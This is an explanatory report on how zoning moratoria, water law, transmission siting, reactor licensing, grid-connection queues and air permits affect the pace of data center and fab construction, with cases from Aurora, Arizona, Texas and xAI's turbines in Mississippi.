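The developer Vantage wanted to build a 500-megawatt data center called Trident across the street from homes in northeast Aurora, a large Denver suburb. It would have been the largest announced in Colorado and could have received up to $39 million in city tax rebates, according to OutFront Magazine (2026). The zoning allowed it by right, and Vantage had already applied. A new moratorium would not have affected it, as council member Curtis Gardner said in Denver7's *Vantage asks Aurora to freeze new data center rules*.

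In August 2026, Aurora's city council rejected a six-month moratorium on data centers by 6–5, with Mayor Mike Coffman breaking the tie, and voted to write development standards instead (Denver7, *Aurora City Council rejects six-month data center ban*). Coffman later visited the Trident site and changed his mind. He tried to bring the moratorium back in October, but the council refused to reconsider its vote (CBS News, *Aurora City Council refuses to reconsider vote for moratorium on data centers*).

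Residents kept filling the meetings and filed 171 pages of comments in three weeks. Vantage offered to look for a site farther from homes and asked the city to hold off on new rules for at least 90 days while it searched, but Coffman refused. On November 23 the company gave up the site, citing community concerns, according to Denver7's *Vantage drops plans for Trident data center site after community concerns*. Vantage had promised more than 3,000 construction jobs but only 30 to 50 permanent ones.

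Vantage abandoned a site where the zoning already allowed it to build. But it also wanted a tax rebate, and it may need the goodwill of local officials wherever it builds next. The council was discussing a ban on future sales tax incentives for data centers that night, according to CBS News' *Aurora passes partial data center moratorium*. The company says it is looking at other sites, so Colorado may still get the capacity, but later.

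The same evening, the council unanimously adopted a moratorium. It covers much of the city until September 30, 2027, or until new regulations are ready, whichever comes first. It leaves out undeveloped land in the east, which the city considers suitable for data centers.

Days later, residents learned that Microsoft had applied to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet in the same part of the city. According to city documents described in CBS News' *Aurora's plan to have no new data centers in the Colorado city* (2026), Microsoft first applied in October and revised its application on November 20, and the city began its formal review on November 23, hours before the vote. OutFront Magazine instead describes a last-minute filing made hours before the moratorium took effect. The moratorium stops the review of new applications, so it appears not to cover Microsoft's project.

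Whatever Microsoft's reasons for filing then, a council that debates a moratorium for three months gives every developer time to apply. A council can avoid such a rush only by adopting the moratorium with little notice, which leaves less time to hear from residents and landowners.

### Statewide pauses in New York and Maine

States have considered moratoria too. In early 2026 Sightline Climate counted more than ten new state proposals in one month, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). By the end of March, Data Center Watch had found proposals in 14 states, with sponsors from both parties.

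Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill and it did not become law. Data Center Watch says the state was "within one House vote" of the country's first statewide ban. A bill in Oklahoma also failed.

By mid-June, New York's legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers, as Rogelberg reported. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, which covers sites of 50 megawatts or more. Lawyers who have examined the order find no fixed end date in it, although the press also calls it a one-year pause.

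The end date matters to a developer because most projects have some time to spare. The campus in the earlier example needs 30 months for permitting and construction but has to wait 48 months for the grid, so it could start permitting 18 months late and still open on time. If grid work continues during the pause, a 12-month pause wouldn't delay the opening, and a 24-month pause would delay it by six months. When nobody knows how long the pause will last, lenders have to allow for the longer one, and a developer may choose another state even if the pause turns out to be short.

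The 50-megawatt threshold also gives developers a reason to propose smaller sites. Smaller sites would be of little use for training the largest AI models on a single campus, but they could work for data centers that serve customers and can be spread over several locations.

An executive order is easier to undo than a law because a governor can amend or revoke it without the legislature. It works through the agencies the governor controls. Towns keep their zoning powers while an order is in effect, so a developer may still need a local board's approval after the state resumes issuing permits.

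### Legal limits on local refusal

American cities and counties get their zoning powers from their states, which can limit or revoke those powers. Some of these limits already protect data centers. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers have begun suing over refusals and winning.

Landowners can argue that a ban on data centers is exclusionary zoning. Courts developed this doctrine mainly against suburbs that used zoning to keep out cheaper housing, but some states apply it to any lawful use of land. In Pennsylvania, a landowner can challenge an ordinance that leaves no place in the municipality for a lawful use. If the court agrees, it can order officials to let the landowner's project proceed. Michigan law forbids a locality to exclude a use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it and a suitable site.

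Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a very large data center in September 2025. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, claiming exclusionary zoning. The township settled within weeks and allowed the project, so no court decided whether there was a demonstrated need for the data center. The threat of a suit may be enough to make a small township allow a project, since it would have to pay to fight a developer with far more money.

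The doctrine is much weaker against a locality that allows data centers somewhere. A town can confine them to an industrial district, require minimum distances from homes and limit noise, as long as a developer could realistically meet the rules. This gives officials a reason to write strict standards instead of a ban.

Moratoria face separate challenges, the most basic being that the locality had no authority to adopt one. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2001, in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam*, that state law did not give municipalities the power to suspend development while they revised their codes. Other states allow moratoria but limit their length or require officials to justify them.

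A landowner can also argue that a moratorium takes property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. The US Supreme Court made this argument difficult to win in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). It held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and that courts should weigh the circumstances, including the length of the delay. The Court suggested that moratoria of more than a year deserve special skepticism. Aurora's will last about ten months if the city does not extend it, and it leaves some land open, so it would be fairly easy to defend against a takings claim.

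Developers who have already made progress on a project may have vested rights, which let them finish under the old rules. In some states, these rights begin with a complete application, while others require a permit or substantial spending on construction. The earlier the rights vest, the fewer projects a moratorium can stop, and the more a developer gains by filing early.

States can also override local rules with state law, which is called preemption. Both opponents and supporters of data centers are pressing them to do so. Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026) reports that about ten Colorado cities and counties adopted pauses in 2026, while Douglas County approved a $19 million tax rebate for a data center. Aurora residents who opposed Trident want state rules, and one told CBS News that going city by city "is not working". Developers would often welcome state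 rules that prevented cities from refusing data centers. Phil Weiser, the Democratic nominee for governor that year, opposed a statewide ban.

In Texas, whether a local government can block a data center depends largely on whether the site is inside a city. Cities can zone, and San Marcos used that power to refuse a $1.5 billion campus. Counties generally cannot zone, and much of the cheap land is outside city limits. When commissioners in rural Hood County considered a moratorium early in 2026, a state senator warned them that they had no authority to impose one, and they voted it down.

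## Can water law stop a fab or a data center?

So far, counties that can't refuse a project through zoning have rarely stopped it by denying it water. Most developers that lost one source of water found another, or changed their cooling so that they needed very little.

### Who gets the water

Eastern states traditionally follow riparian rights, under which anyone who owns land beside a river or lake may make reasonable use of its water. In a shortage, all the owners are supposed to cut back. Many of these states now also require permits for large withdrawals.

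Most western states use prior appropriation, under which holders of the oldest water rights get their water first in a shortage. They don't need to own land on the river and can usually sell their rights, as long as the state finds the change in use won't harm other users.

Suppose a river normally carries 100 units of water a day. A farm has held a right to 50 units since 1890, and a city has held a right to 30 since 1920. In 2026, a data center obtains a right to the remaining 20. Then a drought cuts the river's flow to 60 units a day.

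| User | Normal flow | Drought | Drought, if the data center had bought 20 units from the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm (1890) | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| City (1920) | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Data center | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The data center loses its water first, the city loses two-thirds of its supply, and the farm loses nothing. But if the data center had bought part of the farm's right, it would have kept the 1890 date and received all its water. States often let a buyer take only the amount the farm actually consumed, so a real purchase might yield less. Even so, a company that needs little water and has a lot of money can usually buy a senior right.

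Phoenix and Tucson get some of their water by canal from the Colorado River. Their right to it is junior, because Congress ranked the canal's supply behind most of California's in 1968. Grist reports that in the worst case the federal government could cut almost all of these deliveries, which equal about a quarter of the region's water use.

Texas landowners can generally pump the groundwater under their land, subject to the rules of any local groundwater district, while other states require a permit for each large well.

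Most data centers never apply for a water right, because they buy from a city utility that already has one. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku 2026) compiles figures for 65 facilities worldwide, probably large ones. Drinking water, mainly from municipal systems, made up 76 percent of their withdrawals. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, nearly seven times as much as a large American office building, and the largest withdrew 3.9 million.

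A utility also has to plan for the hottest day of the year. A data center's peak daily water demand can be 3 to 30 times its average, while a hospital's is usually less than 3 times. A city may therefore have enough water for the year but lack the pipes and treatment capacity to meet demand on that day.

The supply contract gives a city more control than water law does. It can often decline to serve land outside its boundaries, and it can set conditions for large users. According to Grist, Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale cap what industrial sites may use and require those that want more to buy extra supplies. Large users have brought Mesa about 7,800 acre-feet this way. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough for two or three homes for a year.)

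Residents can't always find out what their city has agreed to. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that when a newspaper requested figures on Google's water use in The Dalles, Oregon, the city sued to keep them secret because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

### Arizona's different rules for housing and industry

Arizona passed its Groundwater Management Act in 1980, after farms, cities and industry had spent decades pumping water faster than nature replaced it. The act created active management areas, groundwater basins under the state's strictest controls. According to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *AMA Conservation Programs Report* (2025), nobody in these areas may irrigate new farmland, a new well needs a permit, and anyone pumping more than a small amount needs a groundwater right or a withdrawal permit. Under the assured-supply rule, a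 developer must also prove that it has enough water for 100 years before building a new housing subdivision.

In 2023 a state model projected that about 4 percent of the Phoenix area's groundwater demand over the next century would go unmet, according to the business promotion group GPEC (2025). Arizona stopped approving subdivisions that would depend on that groundwater. It has since allowed subdivisions served by utilities that can show a 100-year supply for all their customers. AMWUA's *A Path Forward for Water-Secure Growth in Arizona* describes the first utility approved this way, a water company west of Phoenix.

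The assured-supply rule doesn't apply to a data center with its own well. It covers only subdivisions, generally of six or more homes, according to the law firm Gammage & Burnham. A company that supplies itself needs a groundwater right, and it can buy one that dates from before the 1980 act. One common type of right lets its owner use the water "for any non-irrigation purpose at any location", subject to limits on moving groundwater between areas. With state approval, the owner can pump the water from a new well in the same management area.

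A company without an old right can apply for an industrial permit if its site lies outside any utility's service area. Under the Arizona Legislature's *45-515. General industrial use permits; conditions for issuance; duration of permit*, the state "shall issue" the permit if the applicant meets the conditions, including that no uncommitted canal water is available at the normal price. As with by-right zoning, officials don't decide whether the project is a good use of water.

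In 2024 the developer Tract took over a stalled housing project in Buckeye, a fast-growing suburb west of Phoenix, for a $20 billion data center complex. Tract plans to drill its own wells, although new housing in the area can't rely on local groundwater. Homebuilders complain of unequal treatment, according to Circle of Blue. Buckeye's mayor told Grist that the complex would use less water than the roughly 2,000 homes it replaced. But a city planning document lets Tract pump up to 2,000 acre-feet a year, enough for 4,000 to 6,000 average homes, so the mayor's claim holds only if Tract uses far less than its limit.

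One argument for treating subdivisions and data centers differently is that a family can't easily judge whether its water will last, while a company can assess the risk. But the company's assessment doesn't protect its neighbors, because a data center's well lowers the water table as much as a subdivision's would. The volumes are modest, though. The sustainability group Ceres projects that Phoenix-area data centers could eventually use about 11,000 acre-feet a year directly, while the area's farms use about 580,000, according to Phoenix New Times.

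### TSMC's fabs in Phoenix

A fab can't do without water as easily as a data center can, because it uses ultrapure water to wash microscopic particles off silicon wafers. The city of Phoenix supplies water to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC under a development agreement that assures it 11.4 million gallons a day, according to Real Estate Daily News. In AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona begins construction on new industrial water plant* (2025), TSMC cites the state's and city's long-term water plans as one reason it chose Phoenix.

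The first three fabs would together use 16.4 million gallons a day, but the city would have to supply only about 4.2 million, according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025). (Real Estate Daily News puts total use at 17.2 million.) Reuse makes up the difference, and without it the fabs would need more water than the city has promised.

TSMC now recycles about 65 percent of its water in Phoenix. A new treatment plant, due in 2028, should raise that to 85 percent at first and later to 90, according to AZBEX. The city would still supply about a quarter of the total, more than the tenth that 90 percent recycling would suggest, presumably because some water evaporates before the plant can treat it.

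Water law doesn't seem to have delayed the fabs. The city had water to sell and wanted the factory. Grist reports that non-residential customers now account for about 24 percent of the city's water use, up only 2 percent since 2021. Other businesses may have less water available later. Sarah Porter of Arizona State University's Kyl Center for Water Policy points out that once a city commits water to one large user, others can't use it.

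### Project Blue

Tucson refused to supply water to Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data center campus on the city's southeastern edge with a planned load of about 1 gigawatt. Pima County approved the rezoning in the summer of 2025. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, then asked Tucson to annex the site, which would have given it city water, with treated wastewater for the long term. In August 2025, after strong public opposition, the city council voted unanimously against any involvement in the project.

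Beale returned to the county with a different design. In December the supervisors voted 3–2 for an agreement that commits the company to closed-loop air cooling and to water rights secured through the state. In January 2026 the state approved two wells on the site. They may pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year, but Beale expects to use 17 to 22, mostly for kitchens and bathrooms, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. Filling the cooling loop will take another one to three million gallons, and Beale says manufacturers recommend replacing that water every five to ten years.

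Because the city refused, the campus switched from recycled wastewater to a much smaller amount of groundwater. The new agreement came four months after the refusal, but the wait may not have delayed the opening, because regulators were still considering the project's power agreement then.

Opponents then found that construction also needs water, to control dust. In late April the contractor got a construction meter from Tucson's water utility and trucked water to the site. When the city found out, it withdrew the meter and demanded two acre-feet of water credits in return. Days later, county inspectors cited the contractor for dust violations, and Beale paused some site work while the contractor looked for another source of water. In July a local recycling business stopped selling water to the site after a public backlash, according to *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*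 (Cree, 2026).

Project Blue was still under way in November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (2026). Beale had said in the spring that it would open in 2028. Later developers may face stricter terms. Pima County has paused new data centers, and its staff have proposed banning open-loop cooling, which uses a lot of water. The supervisors are due to vote in December, according to KJZZ's *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules* (2026).

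### Saving water takes electricity

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat that must be removed. Evaporative cooling does this by evaporating water, usually in a tower. Each liter carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a system that relied entirely on evaporation would need about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Cooley and Shimabuku cite an estimate of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing for AI data centers. The modeled average for all US data centers in 2023 was 0.36 liters, partly because many sites evaporate little or no water for much of the year.

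"Closed-loop" means only that the liquid cooling the servers stays in its pipes. The liquid still has to release its heat. Some designs use an evaporative tower for this, but Project Blue will release the heat to the outside air. Fans can do this in mild weather, but on a hot afternoon the air may not cool the liquid enough, so operators run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines.

Chillers matter most to a campus with a limited grid connection. Suppose a campus may draw 500 megawatts, and on the hottest afternoon each megawatt of computing requires 1.15 megawatts in total with evaporative cooling or 1.35 with air cooling. (These ratios are invented but plausible.) The campus could then run 435 megawatts of computing with evaporative cooling, but only 370 with air cooling. Running all 435 with air cooling would require a 587-megawatt connection. A limit on water could therefore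 lead the project to request 87 more megawatts from the grid, when it is often already waiting for a connection.

Evaporation would save that power but use a lot of water. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, 435 megawatts of computing running all year would consume about 5,600 acre-feet, enough for at least 11,000 homes. A compromise is to evaporate water only when the grid is under the most strain. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend that water and power utilities plan together so that data centers can use water to reduce peak power demand. Microsoft says that its water-cooled sites in Arizona consume water only above 85°F, though it will build only zero-water data centers there from now on. A complete ban on open-loop cooling, like the one proposed in Pima County, would rule out this compromise.

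Better hardware should make air cooling cheaper. Nvidia says its newest racks can run on coolant at 45°C (113°F), and outside air can cool liquid that warm without chillers in most climates. Air cooling would still be difficult on a Tucson afternoon when the air is nearly as hot as the coolant. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favors technological solutions, argues that the industry has to move away from water-heavy cooling anyway as chips get hotter and are packed more densely.

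Power plants also use water. Cooley and Shimabuku report estimates that data centers consume 2.4 to 12 times as much water indirectly, mostly through electricity generation, as on site. A design that saves water on site but needs more power may move the consumption to another river basin, unless the extra power comes from solar panels, wind turbines or gas plants that don't use evaporative cooling.

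SpaceX's proposed Colossus 3, a 6-gigawatt campus in southeastern Arizona, would use dry cooling and only about 10 acre-feet of water a year, according to *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026). Generating its power could take far more. The project plans to use gas turbines until the local power cooperative can supply it. Even efficient wet-cooled gas plants typically evaporate around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so they would consume about 32,000 acre-feet a year if they supplied all 6 gigawatts around the clock. Plants with other cooling systems could use far less. County planning commissioners are due to vote on December 9, and state water officials must also review the plan, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026).

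### Has water law stopped anything?

In the clearest recent case of a court cutting off a data center's water, the cutoff lasted only weeks. In August 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court paused state proceedings over Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center campus, after conservationists challenged the state's approval of groundwater for its construction. On September 17 the justices unanimously denied the emergency petition and lifted the pause without explanation. By then, builders had used 197 million gallons of water, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (2026).

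In California's Imperial County, the developer of a proposed AI data center sued the local irrigation district for Colorado River water in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). A judge halted the project in September, but under the state's environmental review law rather than water law.

A Chilean court also relied on environmental review, but the issue there was water. Google received approval in 2020 for a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that could have drawn up to 169 liters a second, or about 3.9 million gallons a day. Residents and the municipality objected during a long drought. In February 2024, Santiago's environmental court partly annulled the approval because officials had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google said it would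 restart the application with air cooling. The ruling stopped the original design and delayed Google by years, but it didn't forbid a data center on the site.

Developers may avoid places where they expect to be refused water, and those decisions wouldn't show up in court records. The pattern of construction suggests such avoidance is uncommon. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. The mayor of Buckeye told Grist that "the trick now isn't water" but getting enough power.

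Water has affected data centers mainly through politics and changes to their design. The town of Marana, near Tucson, bars its utility from supplying drinking water for data center cooling, and Beale has proposed an air-cooled campus there too, according to KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*. Such a rule doesn't block a project, but it does increase the project's power use.

A fab can't redesign its systems to avoid a water shortage as easily as a data center can, and in a severe drought it may depend on the government to put it ahead of other users. No typhoon made landfall in Taiwan in 2020, and by spring 2021 the island was in its worst drought in more than 50 years. The government stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares, roughly a fifth of the island's irrigated farmland, and compensated the farmers. In parts of central Taiwan, homes and businesses lost their tap water for two days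 a week. Fabs in the affected areas kept running, though they had to cut their water use by up to 15 percent and trucked in some water.

Taiwan's Water Act ranks public supply above farming and farming above industry, and it lets officials suspend other rights to protect public supply. Fabs buy much of their water from the public utility, which helped the government keep them supplied despite industry's lower rank. TSMC has since expanded its use of recycled water. The company's *A Practitioner of Green Power* projects that its reclamation plant in southern Taiwan will be able to supply up to 36,000 metric tons a day in 2026, or about 9.5 million gallons.

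## Why are power plants and power lines slow to approve?

Much of a data center developer's wait for power is for turbines, transformers and construction crews, but some is for approval. Interstate power lines take longest to approve, because any state on the route can refuse. An air permit for a gas plant usually takes about a year, less than the wait for a large turbine. Federal regulators have recently ruled on applications for new reactors in two years or less.

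### Power lines between states

The federal government licenses interstate gas pipelines, but it has no general authority to approve electric lines. A developer needs consent from the utility commission or siting board of each state the line crosses, and from any federal agency whose land it crosses. A state in the middle of the route gets the towers but little of the electricity, so its commission may have no reason to agree, and one refusal can stop the whole line.

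Congress tried to limit this veto in 2005 by creating backstop siting authority. The Department of Energy can designate a corridor where the grid is congested, and inside it the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can permit a line if a state has not decided within a year. In 2009 an appeals court ruled that the commission could not use this authority to permit a line that a state had rejected. Two years later another court threw out the only two corridors the department had designated. Congress extended the authority to cover rejected lines in 2021, but at the end of 2024 the department was still studying three possible corridors and the commission had never permitted a line this way. Designating a corridor can also require a NEPA review, so a developer who relies on the backstop may have to wait for another federal study.

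SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, needed approval from both states and from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land on the route.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Development begins |
| 2015 | Bureau approves a route |
| 2018 | New Mexico's commission rejects the line but lets the developer reapply |
| December 2020 | Developer applies to the bureau to change the route |
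| May 2023 | Bureau approves the changes |
| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| June 2026 | Wind farm and line fully operational |

Construction took less than three of SunZia's 18 years, according to the dates in Reuters' *Biggest ever U.S. clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* and NS Energy's *Pattern Energy launches SunZia energy project in US*. The developer had to apply a second time partly because the Defense Department had objected to the route, according to AZPM's *US greenlights major transmission line for renewable energy*. The Bureau of Land Management (2023) said it was amending only four components of a route it had already approved. Even so, two and a half years passed between the new application and the final decision, according to the Federal Permitting Dashboard. That is about the median for a full environmental impact statement.

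The two rounds of federal review account for up to nine and a half of the 15 years before construction began on SunZia. The five years between them are harder to explain. New Mexico's refusal falls in that period, but a transmission line also needs customers and lenders, and they may have been waiting for the permits. A data center developer can't plan around a wait that long, and will usually look for land near existing lines or generate power on site.

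### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally approves a reactor twice, first with a construction permit to build it and then with an operating license to load fuel and run it. Developers can instead seek a combined license. The NRC took about four years to grant combined licenses for the last two reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, and construction then took more than a decade.

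In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) tells the agency to enforce the deadline by capping the hourly fees it charges applicants, and to pause the deadline only when the applicant is at fault. In the order, Trump blames the NRC because only two reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. But the agency issued combined licenses for 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and companies finished only the two at Vogtle and left the other 12 unfinished or unbuilt, mostly because of cost.

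The NRC has issued three construction permits for advanced commercial reactor projects since the order.

| Project | Capacity | Application | Permit | Months from application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | 345 MW | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (TVA) | 300 MW | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 |
| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | 320 MW | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 |

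The NRC's own figures are lower because it counts from the start of its formal review, about two months after the application arrives. By that count, Clinch River took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The applicants had also done a lot of work before applying. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, already held a permit certifying that the Clinch River site was suitable. Dow and X-energy had been working with the NRC since 2018, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*.

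Part of the time saved came from a shorter environmental review. Long Mott needed only an environmental assessment, which took less than a year, while impact statements for earlier commercial reactors took three to six years, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott’s Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. An assessment gives the public less chance to comment. Asked about license renewals, NRC chairman Ho Nieh acknowledged that an assessment doesn't include a comment period on a draft, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

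All three projects still need operating licenses. According to POWER's *A Historic First*, TerraPower expects to finish building by February 2031 and plans to apply for its license after that. If it does wait until then, a review of up to 18 months would delay the opening. Applying during construction would avoid most of that delay.

For now, unsettled funding and investment decisions limit these reactors more than approval does. TVA has announced no construction date and is still negotiating over who pays. Dow expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027. The three projects total less than 1 gigawatt, while the order's goal of 400 gigawatts by 2050, up from about 100, would require adding roughly 12 gigawatts a year.

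At that rate the NRC could limit how many reactors can be approved each year. It is rewriting its rules while it reviews applications, and in May 2026 it had 33 rulemakings under way, compared with the usual three to six a year. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs there. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Repeat designs should take less work to review. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that new hearing rules generally put reactors that reuse an already built design on a 12-month track, but few companies have such a design yet.

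### The queue for a grid connection

Part of the wait for a grid connection is for permission. Even if the wires are in place, a data center can't draw power until the utility and the grid operator finish their studies and agree to the terms.

Grid operators traditionally studied connection requests one at a time, assuming that the projects ahead in the queue would be built. When one of those projects dropped out, operators often had to redo the studies for the projects behind it. Because an application costs little compared with a data center campus, developers apply for more projects than they intend to build, and everybody waits longer.

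In August 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts from more than 1,800 projects, while its record demand was 91 gigawatts, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). About 90 percent of the requested power was for data centers. Thomas Gleeson, the state's chief utility regulator, had said in June that much of the requested demand would never arrive. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, is meant to discourage speculative requests. Applicants must now prove they control a site, disclose duplicate requests within Texas, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

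ERCOT was about to start studying requests of 75 megawatts or more in batches, so it could divide the available capacity among each group. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told state officials to stop approving data center connections until they had audited every project's financing, ownership, power and water use, and effects on neighbors. ERCOT postponed the first batch study.

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says the pause may not apply in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's territory, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. So for seven weeks, a developer could get around the pause by installing gas turbines. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers too, which closed off much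 of that route.

During the second pause, two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The regulator suspended those permits, shut down its automated electronic filing system and made applicants file on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Its first data center permit after the pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

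Grid connections are still on hold, and the utility commission is due to discuss ERCOT's audit findings on December 17. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, wants a pause of her own that would last until legislators pass stricter rules.

With their grid connections at stake, developers of 93 percent of 465 projects answered the audit's questions. Only 28 of 377 companies had replied to an earlier state survey on water and power, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. If the state uses the audit answers to remove speculative requests, later studies should go faster. But serious projects in the first batch will have lost more than four months by the December meeting, and many will open later as a result, since connecting to the grid is often the longest wait.

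### Air permits for gas plants

A developer who builds a gas plant to avoid the grid queue needs an air permit under the Clean Air Act before construction starts. In places that meet national air standards, a plant generally faces heavier review as a major source if it could emit more than 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons for some types of plant, including most large ones that use steam turbines. The applicant must then install the best available pollution controls and model the effect on local air. The agency drafts a permit, takes public comments and decides. Where the air doesn't meet the standards, the controls are stricter and the applicant must also pay for emission cuts elsewhere.

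Federal law gives the agency a year to decide once a major-source application is complete, and developers commonly allow 12 to 18 months including preparation. Permits for smaller sources often take a few months, so many developers accept a legal limit on how many hours their generators run, which keeps potential emissions below the major-source threshold.

Waiting for a permit often doesn't delay a project. Some large gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), and a developer can order them before the permit is issued. The main restriction during the wait is on building, and the Environmental Protection Agency has proposed to loosen it. But if a company can get turbines immediately by renting small ones on trailers, the permit may be its only delay.

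### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, ran as many as 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis. The civil rights group NAACP said the turbines had no permits. xAI later removed 20 of them and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental agency told xAI it needed no air permit, writing that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a trailer. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI began installing them on August 1 and had at least 27 on site by April 2026, with a capacity of 495 megawatts. The complaint puts their potential emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause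 smog, at about 1,700 tons a year. That is nearly seven times the higher of the two thresholds for a major source.

xAI did apply for a permanent plant. The state approved 41 turbines on March 10, 2026, after hearings at which hundreds of residents turned out and every speaker was opposed, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026). But the permanent turbines were late, and the company kept adding temporary ones. By October it had 69. Mississippi allows temporary turbines to run for 12 months, and the state gave some of them five more, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

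The NAACP sued in April. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data center a matter of "paramount national security" and arguing that the federal government could end such suits. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, because Congress had let private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act even when governments choose not to. On October 30 she rejected xAI's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. She has not decided whether to order the turbines shut down while the case continues.

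xAI gained at least seven months of extra power by starting before it had a permit, from August 2025 until the approval in March 2026. The gain is actually larger, because the permitted plant was still unfinished that autumn. In August 2026 the company promised to replace the unpermitted turbines but said this could take at least a year, according to *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

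Fines alone probably wouldn't have made waiting the cheaper choice. The Clean Air Act allows civil penalties of about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court treated 27 turbines as 27 violations and imposed the maximum for a full year, xAI would owe about $1.2 billion, but courts usually impose far less. At Nieboer's cost per megawatt for a site with chips but no power, waiting a year for 495 megawatts would cost $4.2 billion to $7.3 billion. The comparison is rough, because xAI installed the turbines over several months and not all of their capacity would have served computers, but the gap is wide. Meanwhile, neighbors breathed exhaust from turbines that lacked the pollution controls a permit might have required.

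Other developers can't easily copy this, because xAI had a letter from the state regulator before it installed anything in Southaven, and Brown's ruling makes such letters much less reliable as protection. A shutdown order would also hurt more than a fine. If Brown orders the temporary turbines off before the permanent plant is ready, xAI will have too little power to run the chips in its data center.

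## How fast does China build, and why?

Chinese companies usually finish a large nuclear reactor within six years of starting construction, while French and American projects take about twice as long. China also opens several long-distance power lines a year, while the developer of SunZia, the line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent 15 years getting to construction. Central control over approvals explains much of the difference in speed for power lines. With reactors, China saves most of the time during construction, and the main reason seems to be that its companies keep building designs they already know.

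### Reactors

The State Council, China's cabinet, approves reactors in batches. World Nuclear News gives the figures up to 2024 in *China approves 11 new reactors* and later figures in *Ten new reactors approved in China* and *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026).

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
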